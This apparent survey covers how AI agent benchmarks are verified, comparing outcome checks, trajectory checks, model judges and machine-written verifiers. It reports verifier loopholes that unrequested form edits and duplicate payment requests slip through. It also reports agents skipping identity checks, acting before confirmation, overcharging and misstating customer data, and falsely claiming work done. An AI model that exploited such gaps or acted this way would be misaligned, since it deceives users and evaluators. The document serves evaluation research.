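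The tasks also suit this method because a request for a form with particular values in particular fields usually has only one correct record, unlike a request for a slide deck.

Although the sample of 24 contained no wrong verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Lù and colleagues' experts did find false rejections in WorkArena, whose program passed 34 of the 37 runs they considered successful and none they considered failures. In WorkArena++, whose tasks combine several steps like those in WorkArena, the program passed only 38.5% of the successful runs. The low error rate for single forms therefore doesn't necessarily hold for longer tasks on the same platform.

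Dong and colleagues' result also does not show that WorkArena's passes are right, because their sample contained no passes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested this by planting errors in runs known to be correct. In 93 runs, the error was an omission, such as leaving a requested field empty or not submitting the form. The verifier rejected 84 of these, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default. The verifier also rejected all 75 runs that correctly completed a task differing from the requested one by a single value.

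The verifier did much worse with changes that nobody had requested. Abrich filled in an extra field on the form, submitted it and then ran the verifier. In all 36 pairs of runs that produced usable evidence, the verifier passed both the altered run and the correct one. WorkArena has a script on the page that sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. But the script stores the flag in the page, and submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier can read it.

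In normal use, WorkArena's software runs the verifier after every step, so it can catch some of these changes before the agent submits the form. Abrich tested this with 12 extra fields. The verifier caught all 12 when the agent filled them in first. When the agent filled them in last, it caught the four drop-down menus but missed the eight fields for text or links to other records. According to Abrich, the browser reports a change in a menu immediately but a change in the other fields only when the user leaves them, which is too late if the user leaves by clicking "Submit".

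AppWorld's verifiers had a related gap in a task that asks the agent to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests match each new request to a coworker but don't count the requests, so an agent that asked the same person twice would pass. Abrich found duplicates like this in all six variants of two tasks, out of 48 variants of 16 tasks tested. AppWorld's tests catch other unintended changes, as Kovalenko and Redchych point out, but they need a separate count to catch duplicates.

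Abrich chose the errors after reading the verifiers' code, so these results show that the gaps exist, not how often agents fall into them. In AppWorld's published runs, agents repeated a payment request in 29 of the 249 runs that created one, but all 29 had failed anyway. (Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect.)

Both gaps were easy to close. Adding one count per task made AppWorld's tests reject all six duplicates while still accepting the six correct runs. For WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page. The repaired verifier rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

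## The same runs graded with and without the trajectory

An audit shows how often a verifier is wrong, but usually not whether more evidence would have corrected it. Researchers can test this by grading the same runs twice and changing only what the grader sees or which rules it applies. Several teams did this in 2026. Their headline figures suggest that grading by outcome passes a large share of runs that broke a rule, but the teams define a broken rule very differently.

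### A model judge with the rules in front of it

Ye and colleagues compared Claw-Eval's full grading pipeline with a plain model judge (a single call to Gemini 3 Flash) on more than 2,000 runs by five models. The pipeline flagged 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12 of them (44%). The pipeline also flagged 118 robustness failures, in which an agent did not recover from an error, and the judge missed 15 (13%).

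Ye and colleagues call this kind of judging "trajectory-opaque", which is misleading, because the judge received the whole transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It lacked only the services' own logs and the snapshot of what the agent left behind. When Ye and colleagues added the complete logs, the judge missed the same 12 safety violations and one more robustness failure than before, and it raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs.

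Missing evidence therefore doesn't explain the gap on safety. The pipeline's code applies its list of forbidden actions the same way every time. The judge had the same rules but applied them unreliably, and it sometimes produced justifications for what the agent had done. The 12 violations it missed were substantive, and included irreversible actions taken before the user had confirmed, unauthorized transactions, and a change that corrupted data needed later.

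The 27 and 118 cases are the pipeline's own flags, not an independent count of violations, so they leave out any violation the pipeline missed. Two PhD students reviewed the cases where the graders disagreed, without knowing which grader had flagged each one. They agreed with the pipeline on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases. They also reviewed 50 cases that both graders had cleared and found a problem in two. If those 50 were typical of all the runs, both graders would have missed dozens of problems.

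The 44% miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 27 cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 28% to 63%, and the 12 misses came from six families of similar tasks. Ye and colleagues later graded runs by nine more models, and across all 14 models the judge missed 37 of 96 safety violations, or 38.5%. A more capable judge than Gemini 3 Flash might miss fewer.

### Perfect scores and broken rules

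In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) ran three models on τ²-bench, which checks the final database and the agent's messages. They then graded the same runs with AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and model judges to check whether the run followed them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

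Most of these violations were probably trivial. The airline's instructions tell the agent not to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Claude did this 449 times, accounting for 62% of the 723 violations counted in its runs, but it rarely makes a difference to the customer. Sharma and colleagues' wording suggests that 128 of the 140 Claude runs contained this fault. If so, only 12 runs were free of it, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs had it, and it could explain nearly all of the 48 by itself.

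In one perfect run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find any that clashed and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call and four phrases that were too subjective or too polite, such as saying the itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again after cancelling them. Checking again is sensible because a tool call can fail silently. But that step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted for the task, and requiring it risks rejecting good work that takes another path, a problem called trajectory lock-in.

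Other violations were serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required identity check, and it was the only one of the three agents to do so. Yet it never combined text with a tool call, and it had the highest score for following the workflow rules, 80.6 out of 100 compared with Claude's 59.2.

Eleven cases are harder to classify because Claude did arithmetic itself when its instructions required a calculator tool. In the published example, it correctly added $248 and $259. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent that skips an unnecessary tool has made a mistake, and suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from advice.

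AgentPex can't replace a check of the outcome either. At one cut-off that Sharma and colleagues tried, its check of the rules for the agent's responses flagged only 48% of the runs that τ²-bench had marked as failed, partly because a conversation can look fine when the database is wrong.

### Successes that misled the customer

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. A GPT-5 judge then read the policy, the reference and the full transcript. A successful run still counted as a success only if the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

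| Agent | Shop: τ-bench score | Shop: with the six conditions | Airline: τ-bench score | Airline: with the six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In the shop, Mistral-Large-3 dropped from second place to last. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and upheld 124 of the rejections, including 30 of GPT-5's 32. The judge therefore raised few false alarms. The review covered only rejected successes, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

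Some of the rejected successes would have caused real harm:

- A customer with an ordinary membership told GPT-5 that she was a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up her record, which said "regular", and then described her as a Gold member when it transferred her to a human colleague. The database was unchanged, as the task required, so the run passed.
- Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the agent charged $209 to their gift card.
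- Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the record said 11 p.m.

Kimi-K2-Thinking also failed for saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning an exception for cabin upgrades. The omission could matter to a customer who wants an upgrade, but it is much less serious than tripling the price. Under Cao and colleagues' conditions, both count as complete failures, a limitation they acknowledge.

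In another flagged run, the fault lay partly with the benchmark. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered a new booking. The customer agreed, but the program playing the customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. Had it booked, τ-bench would have failed the run, because the reference allowed no change to the database. (The agent had also tried to transfer the customer after the customer refused, so the run was not flawless.)

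A verifier could catch all three harmful examples by comparing what the agent wrote with what the tools returned, without having to find the right sequence of tool calls. Many arguments for grading the trajectory justify only reading the agent's messages along with the database.

### Inserting known faults

In these studies, nobody knew in advance which runs contained faults, so they give a poor estimate of how many faults a grader misses. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, inserted the faults themselves. They started with ten written procedures, for work such as customer service, patient intake and handling dangerous goods, and 20 requests for each. Every request had one clean run. They made six altered copies of it, each with a single fault:

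- The agent omits a required step.
- It follows a branch of the procedure that doesn't apply.
- It carries out steps in the wrong order.
- It takes an extra action.
- It breaks a general rule, such as one on privacy.
- Its output has the wrong form.

That makes 1,400 cases, 1,200 of them with a known fault. Each altered copy differs from its clean run only in that fault, so a grader that gives both the same verdict has missed it.

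Singh and colleagues tested model judges with three amounts of evidence. Some received only the final response. Others also received a record of the run and, at most, a checklist of the expected steps. A third group received a full graph of the steps that the procedure required for that request, including which steps had to come before others. ContractEval instead uses a language model to list the steps it finds in the record, and a program to match them with the expected steps and identify any that are missing, added or out of order. The table shows how often each grader named the right fault, or correctly reported that a run had none.

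| Case | Final response only (average of four models) | GPT-5.4 with the record | GPT-5.4 with the record and the graph | Program, steps listed by GPT-4o | Program, steps listed by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Omitted step | 0% | 25.0% | 21.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong branch | 76.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| Wrong order | 0% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 100% | 91.5% |
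| Extra action | 0% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 41.5% | 85.5% |
| Broken general rule | 61.1% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Wrong form of output | 44.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 86.5% |

The zeros in the first column are expected because a final response can read the same whether or not the agent skipped a step. In the next two columns, GPT-5.4 nearly always detected an action that should not have been there but seldom detected a missing or misplaced step. Providing the graph of the expected order didn't help, as GPT-5.4 still marked as clean 185 of the 200 runs with steps in the wrong order. As in Claw-Eval, the improvement came from having code apply the rule.

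The program has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the list of steps. If the model that writes the list splits one action into two, for example, the second looks like an extra action. Singh and colleagues tried four models, and the program caught every faulty run with each of them. But it also flagged 25 of the 200 clean runs with GPT-5.4, and 79 with the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

These results favor the program somewhat, because each type of fault corresponds to one of the scores it calculates and people had checked the expected steps. Real runs can contain several faults at once, or a fault that the agent later repairs. Singh and colleagues also report that ContractEval finds every fault when both lists of steps are known to be correct, but this only confirms that the matching works as intended.

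### The case for ignoring the path

Some benchmark designers deliberately leave the trajectory out of grading. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for an agent to use tools: one call at a time, through programs that each start afresh, or in a notebook that keeps its variables between steps. Its 240 tasks include scheduling meetings and dividing a shopping list among stores to make the best use of gift cards. The verifiers check the final answer and, if the task changes something, the final state. They ignore the agent's code and the sequence of its calls, so the scoring doesn't favor any of the three methods for how it works.

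One of the tasks shows how a path check could go wrong. The agent first finds times when four people are all free. It then learns that one of them can't come, and has to list the additional times that now work. An agent with a notebook can answer from the calendars it has already read, but a verifier that required it to read each calendar again would reject that run. On two-part tasks like this, GPT-5.4 averaged 8 calls in the second part with a notebook and about 31 with programs that started afresh. It also passed more often with the notebook, 87.1% compared with 78.1%.

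Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, their paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench. Any sequence of calls can pass if it produces the right records and no unwanted changes. In 30 of the 507 tasks, the verifier also checks the agent's final response for things like a required disclosure.

This approach catches wrong, missing and extra changes without penalizing an unusual solution. It is also much less likely to fail a run over a trivial breach like those AgentPex found. But Li and colleagues mention agents that update a record before getting the required confirmation. Such an early update, like a skipped identity check, may leave no trace in the final state or the last message.

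### Requiring steps without a script

A verifier can require certain steps without fixing their order. Suppose an agent must check a customer's identity, look up the booking and read the fare rules, in any order, before it pays a refund. A script that fixes one order for the three steps rejects the other five, which are also correct. The task writer can instead require each step to come before the payment. These three conditions accept all six orders and still reject a refund paid before the identity check.

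Singh and colleagues' expected steps form a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves the rest open. The graph of these steps also leaves out branches that don't apply to the request, and an agent may combine neighboring steps. *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark that Apple researchers released in 2024, uses a related method. Its task writers specify "milestones", events that must happen, and "minefields", events that must not. An agent can take any route that reaches the milestones and avoids the minefields.

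The task writer can answer the objection about the calendars by requiring the agent to have read the relevant ones at some point before it responds. Readings from the first part of the conversation would count.

A verifier also needs a way to handle actions that nobody planned for. ContractEval treats any step that matches nothing in the graph as a fault, so an agent could fail for making an extra harmless lookup. A list of forbidden events would allow the lookup but, like Claw-Eval's safety rules, could miss a danger that nobody foresaw. Gaia2's verifier leaves lookups unrestricted. A verifier can usually avoid both problems by doing the same, except for lookups that expose private data, and by comparing the full state before and after the run to catch unexpected changes.

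### Separate verdicts for the outcome and the process

A benchmark can also report the two judgments separately. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer reports an unauthorized payment to a bank and asks to dispute it. Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank that wants the customer to confirm such a report in writing must say so at the time and provide the address. Two agents can file identical disputes when only one has given the customer this notice. Without it, the customer doesn't know that the bank expects a letter.

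The process verdict combines code and a model judge. Code checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. The judge assesses the wording, for example whether the agent made a misleading promise. Yu and colleagues turned requirements from regulations into 53 rule cards, each linking a regulation to the evidence a run should contain.

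Seven models produced 840 runs. Yu and colleagues' percentages work out to 582 runs with the right outcome, of which only 116 also passed the process check. A benchmark that checked only the outcome would have counted the other 466, or 80% of the 582, as full successes.

That 80% needs the same caution as AgentPex's 83%, because a single failed finding by the judge, however minor, fails the whole process. Yu and colleagues also say that a failed process verdict does not establish that the agent broke the law. Still, a failure carries more weight here because the requirements come from regulations instead of a model's prediction of how the task should go. Because the verdicts are separate, readers who distrust the process rules can use the outcome score alone. But a benchmark would have to report violations by severity for readers to tell a missing legal notice from a clumsy sentence.

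Developers can avoid the dispute for some rules about order by making the wrong order impossible. In CXBench's normal setting, the agent can draft a submission but can't send it. The surrounding software submits it only after the customer confirms the details. This kind of control can't ensure that the agent explains the customer's rights clearly, so the conversation still needs checking.

### Which tasks need their path checked

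A task writer can imagine two runs with the same final state and the same last message, and ask whether the user, the company or a regulator would accept one and reject the other. They wouldn't for the shopping list, because if the agent buys the right items for the least money, it doesn't matter which store it looked up first. A path check there would mostly reject correct runs. The same is true of finding a meeting time or totalling a set of payments, provided the agent had permission to read the data.

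The path matters when a refund requires an identity check, when a user has to consent before an irreversible action, when the law requires a notice, or when the agent could do damage and then undo it. In such tasks the verifier needs the tool log, the conversation or both. If the agent deals with a customer, the verifier also needs to compare the agent's statements with the tool results throughout the run, because the agent may give a wrong price or departure time long before its last message.

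Procedural rules, such as using the calculator or keeping text and tool calls apart, should be scored separately unless breaking them has consequences. An agent's developer may want to know about 449 badly formatted messages, but those messages shouldn't affect the grade for whether the agent cancelled the customer's flights correctly.

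## Program checks and model judges compared with human verdicts

Some criteria, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, are harder to check with code than the number of refunds in a database. Verifiers such as TOBench's leave these criteria to a model judge, and some benchmarks let the judge decide the whole verdict. Several teams have tested model judges by having people grade the same runs.

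### Fixed rules and judges on the same web runs

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) is the usual starting point. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning. On one agent's WebArena runs, a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3% of the time, so a grader that matched the researchers nine times in ten would be about as good as another expert.

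The results are precision and recall. Precision is the share of passed runs that the experts considered successful. Recall is the share of successful runs that passed, so a recall of 56% means a false rejection rate of 44%.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
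| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%. If 30 of 100 runs succeeded, then at these rates the programs would pass about 20 runs, 17 correctly and 3 wrongly. The GPT-4o judge would pass about 36, 25 correctly and 11 wrongly. Each would make about 16 errors, including the successful runs it rejected, but the programs would understate the success rate by 10 points and the judge would overstate it by 6.

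Both also got the order of two agents wrong. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o had completed 42.3% of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The programs put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, by 52.6% to 50.0%. (If the judge favored its own model, it didn't show here.)

Some of the judges' mistakes came from missing evidence. In one case, a user wanted the product in the second row of a page, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The judge had no screenshots and accepted the agent's description of the layout. In other cases, the judge overlooked evidence it had. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. A program that checked for a new order would have rejected the run.

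### What later studies found

Newer judges are stricter. On 292 of the same runs, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured their precision at 77% to 89% but their recall at only 35% to 65%, which is close to the results for the fixed rules. The judges received at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, which may have made some successes hard to recognize. A small model called Kev-4B, which returns a probability instead of a written verdict, had higher recall (88.0%) but lower precision (65.3%). Developers can trade precision against recall by changing the probability required for a pass.

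The right balance between false passes and false fails depends on what the verdict is for. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that a false pass releases a broken agent, while a false fail only requires a retry. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release an agent, but in a benchmark, false fails lower the scores of good agents. Their method derives a judge's instructions from runs with known outcomes. It reduced the false-pass rate from 17.3% to 11.5%, but that is a difference of three runs.

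Model judges remain poor at detecting side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the written-verdict judges had F1 scores of 27% to 34% for side effects, where F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Kev-4B, at its normal cut-off, found none of the 19 runs with a side effect. Comparing the database before and after the run detects side effects more reliably.

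High agreement figures can be misleading when most runs have the same outcome. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that WebJudge, a three-stage judge for web agents, agreed with experts on 90% of runs but had an F1 score of 77%. These figures imply that at least 73% of the runs had failed, so a program that rejected every run would have agreed with the experts at least that often. In *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), program checks agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the runs by a "teacher" agent, which had detailed plans to follow. But the teacher succeeded on 757 of 768 tasks, so passing every run would have produced about 98.6% agreement.

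A judge's error rate may also change as agents improve. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges the code changes that 35 agents had submitted for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. The judges accepted more failed changes from the stronger agents, even on the same problems. Stronger agents' failed changes may look more convincing, though some may have been correct and rejected by faulty tests. When Li corrected each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Fiedler's correction with shared error rates had backfired in the same way.

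Li also tested whether an agent's own account of its work misleads the judge. Showing judges the agent's final message did not make them accept more failed code. Lù and colleagues, however, describe a judge that accepted an agent's false claim to have applied a search filter. The results may differ because Li's judges could see the code itself and didn't need to rely on the message.

### LiveMCPBench's changing scores

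A benchmark that relies on a judge can also give different scores from run to run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 passes), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

Some of this variation came from the agent, which did the tasks again each time. The scoring software also makes two new model calls per task. The first lists the key points a good run should cover, and the second judges whether the run covers them. Identical work could therefore be scored against a stricter list the second time. Human annotators wrote steps for the tasks, but the software uses them only if the first call fails.

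Vaghasiya and colleagues define the spread as coming only from the evaluation, but they later acknowledge that it also includes variation in the agent. To measure how much of the spread comes from the judge, they would have to grade stored runs repeatedly, both with a fixed list of key points and with new lists.

The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is large. It would be 4.7 points if every task had an independent 69.4% chance of a pass, and smaller if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. The higher figure suggests that many verdicts were close to chance, or that something like a server outage affected whole runs. The gap between the best and worst of the 23 runs exaggerates the problem for someone comparing two scores, because two runs chosen at random would differ by about 6 points on average.

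Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, separately measured how much a judge's grades vary when it grades the same work repeatedly. Their agents write papers that follow up on published research, and a judge grades each paper, along with its code and logs, against conditions set by scientists. Two model judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%.

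GPT-6-Astra's overall grades were steadier, but Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual rubric items, repeating its answer on 93% to 95% of them compared with 88% to 90% for GPT-6-Astra. A submission meets a condition only if it passes every item, so one changed answer can reverse the result. But if a judge fails a submission on several items, one changed answer makes no difference, which may explain GPT-6-Astra's steadier grades.

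In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing one judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, moved its average agreement with the reference on 3,771 records by at most 0.6 points. The researchers treat this as a limit on the variation between runs, but hundreds of individual verdicts could change in opposite directions without moving the average.

### Tool-Veritas: state checks before the judge

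Vaghasiya and colleagues limit the judge's role in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, code checks called gates inspect the environment to see, for example, whether a file exists or a calendar contains the new event. A judge assesses qualities that code can't express reliably, such as whether the agent communicated well or gave the user an adequate confirmation, only if the run passes every required gate. The judge can fail a run that passed the gates, but it can't overturn a failed gate.

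Six models each attempted 70 tasks, and experts reviewed the records of all 420 runs. The experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 runs, or 95.5%. They considered 365 of the runs successful, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them on 87%. All 19 disagreements were successful runs that Tool-Veritas rejected. It passed none of the 55 failed runs, but with so few failures, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 6%.

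These results almost entirely reflect the state checks. The gates passed 348 runs and the final verdict passed 346, so the judge changed only two verdicts. Without the judge, between 399 and 403 runs would have agreed with the human verdicts, depending on whether those two changes were right. The results support checking with code first, but they provide very little evidence about how well the judge handles the criteria reserved for it.

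At least 17 of the 19 false rejections came from the gates, and the judge couldn't correct them because it can't overturn a failed gate. The errors also lowered some models' scores more than others'. The experts found that GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini each completed 64 tasks, but Tool-Veritas credited them with 62, 61 and 58. A developer who uses this design should have people review a sample of the failed gates and fix the code where it is wrong. Letting the judge overrule the gates would correct some of these errors, but the judge would also pass some failed runs that look convincing.

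### Judges that open the files

A model judge can use tools to open files, query a database or visit a website, as well as read the transcript. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 runs of 155 tasks. For file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state so that the judge could inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%.

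Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1%, more than GPT-5 mini with them, although Shi and colleagues say that their judges with tools consistently beat the best models without them. Their claim does hold for DeepSeek-V3.2. Tools made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a worse judge of file tasks, lowering its F1 score from 69.8% to 62.7%.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the improvement on files and slides came from recognizing more successes:

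| Tasks | False acceptance, without tools | False acceptance, with tools | False rejection, without tools | False rejection, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| PowerPoint | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Excel | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

Even with tools, the judge accepted about half of the failed file runs. In 56% of its errors on these tasks, it misread what the tool returned, and in 37% it drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Only about 7% came from leaving out a tool call or choosing the wrong tool.

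In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it moved only one file from each pair. The judge found all seven pairs, considered the reading under which both copies should move, and then accepted the agent's version as "defensible". The benchmark's script requires both copies to move and applies that reading to every agent, though one can argue about which reading is better. In another case, the judge correctly reported that a required file did not exist, but the software still recorded a pass.

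VeriCUA combines this kind of investigation with the evidence rules described earlier. Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot:

| Environment | Grader | Accuracy | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
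| | VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| | VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 40.0% |

VeriCUA reduced false acceptances on every benchmark, but it reduced false rejections only on AndroidWorld. One reason is that these figures count its abstentions as failures, so abstaining can add false rejections but not false acceptances. The reference verdicts come from the benchmarks' own programs, not from people. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances on OSWorld were successful runs that the official program had wrongly failed.

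When VeriCUA could inspect only the screen on AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs, with an accuracy of 77.0%. When it could also inspect files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and its accuracy rose to the 90.5% shown in the table, with no additional false acceptances. In one run, the user had asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips. The screenshot judge passed the run, while VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media store.

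The advantage is smaller when only a recording is available. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA agreed with people on 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same underlying model and 89.7% for a single call to Claude Opus 4.8. VeriCUA helped more on 284 hard cases, where it scored 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for the single call to the same model and 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

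Investigation also uses many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. On these recordings, VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. On AndroidWorld, where it could query the phone directly, it needed about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds. A developer with access to the machine can often avoid even that much computation by writing a fixed query once for each task.

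### Assigning each criterion to code or a judge

Model judges tend to agree with people more when the question is narrow. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual rubric criteria. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) rated broader qualities and agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about an answer's quality, 83% about its faithfulness and 81% about its usefulness.

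*Into the Unknown* shows a similar decline in agreement within one set of papers. The judge matched the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had followed the research direction. Among the criticisms the rubric covered, it matched them on 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge rated the same discussion as substantive because the paper compared many earlier methods.

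On this evidence, code should decide when a program can compute the answer from the records and the task writer can define in advance which answers are correct. If the answer depends on meaning, code should select the relevant records and a model judge should answer one narrow question about them. If people disagree about a quality, the task writer should set a written standard and test the judge against human scores before relying on it.

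Suppose an agent has to write a report on a company's travel spending. The report must have correct totals, cite sources the agent retrieved, and read clearly.

Code should check the totals. It can add up the expenses in a separately stored copy of the spreadsheet and compare the results with the numbers in the report. If a total appears in a paragraph, a model judge can find and copy it, but code should still do the arithmetic, which WebArena's judge got wrong.

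Checking the citations requires both a program and a model judge. For each link, the program can search the tool log for a successful request that returned the page before the agent finished the report. This catches invented sources and pages that never loaded. The judge can then compare one sentence from the report with the stored text of the page it cites and decide whether the text supports the sentence. Because false rejections add up over many citations, a person should review any citation the judge rejects before the report fails.

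Assessing whether writing is clear requires a model judge, which developers need to calibrate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated gradings made the scores steadier but no more accurate, whereas calibrating them against 30 to 100 essays scored by people removed most of the correctable error. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), which examines the grading of bankers' slide decks, recommends keeping the same judge and settings when comparing systems, and repeating the grading to measure how much it varies. The task writer can replace "Is this clear?" with narrower questions, such as whether the first paragraph states the total and whether the report explains its abbreviations.

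The verifier should run the program checks first. A report with a wrong total then fails however well it's written, and the developer doesn't pay for a model judge to assess its style. If the totals and citations are correct but the clarity score is close to the cut-off, a person should make the final decision.

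## Experiments in having AI write the verifiers

TOBench's pipeline drafts its verifiers automatically, and people then audit every script. That is manageable for 100 tasks, but developers who train agents want tens of thousands, so several teams have let models write verifiers without having a person read each one. One team compared the verifiers' verdicts with trusted ones. The others used the verifiers to train agents and mostly measured the agents' performance.

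### What Veritas gives the model

The simplest way to generate a verifier is to give a coding agent the task and ask for a test. Zhang and colleagues, who released Veritas in November 2026, give three reasons this often goes wrong. The agent sees the starting environment, but the verifier will run later on different evidence. The task text leaves out requirements, such as the confirmation a company's policy requires before a refund. And the agent can't debug its verifier in the usual way, because no attempts at the task exist yet.

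In these experiments, the model receives the task and the starting state of its environment, but no reference solution, benchmark tests or attempts at the task. For τ²-bench, the task includes its author's note on what it is meant to test, which gives the model more information than an ordinary request would. If, in a trial, the finished program crashes or passes an attempt known to be wrong, the model gets one chance to rewrite it. On τ²-bench, the trial only confirms that the program loads.

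A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, including its instructions, tools and limits. Veritas is built on an existing harness, OpenCode, and adds a list of the available evidence, a library of domain rules, and a set of authoring principles.

The instructions begin with the evidence list. For τ²-bench, the list contains the messages and the database before and after the run. For Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on a command line, it contains only the files the agent leaves behind. Every check must use evidence from the list. If comparing the starting and final states can settle a requirement, the verifier must go by that comparison, regardless of what the agent said. Zhang and colleagues added this rule after seeing verifiers accept runs in which the conversation contradicted the database.

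In one τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. The researchers took a correct run and deleted the call that logged the verification. Plain OpenCode's verifier still passed it, because the agent had asked for the customer's date of birth and she had given it. Veritas's verifier required the database record and rejected the run.

The rule library contains 19,603 entries in files that the model can search. Most of them, 18,828, cover finance and law and come from PRBench, a collection of expert grading criteria. The other 775 come from τ²-bench itself: 77 assertions from airline tasks outside the evaluation and 698 titles of the simulated bank's policy documents. The model turns only the relevant entries into checks. Because the rules concern what an agent did or said, Veritas uses the library only when the verifier will receive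 the trajectory. Of the four benchmarks with executable verifiers, only τ²-bench meets this condition.

In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy ticket and wants her full free baggage allowance. The policy gives her one bag, but the model writing the verifier can't see the policy. Claude Code, another harness, searched the database, found no bags on any basic-economy reservation and wrote a check requiring zero bags. With Veritas's additions, it found a rule from another task that gives silver members two free bags in economy, and guessed that basic economy allows one fewer. The guess was right, but a company generating verifiers for its own agent could supply the policy.

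The nine authoring principles are the same for every task:

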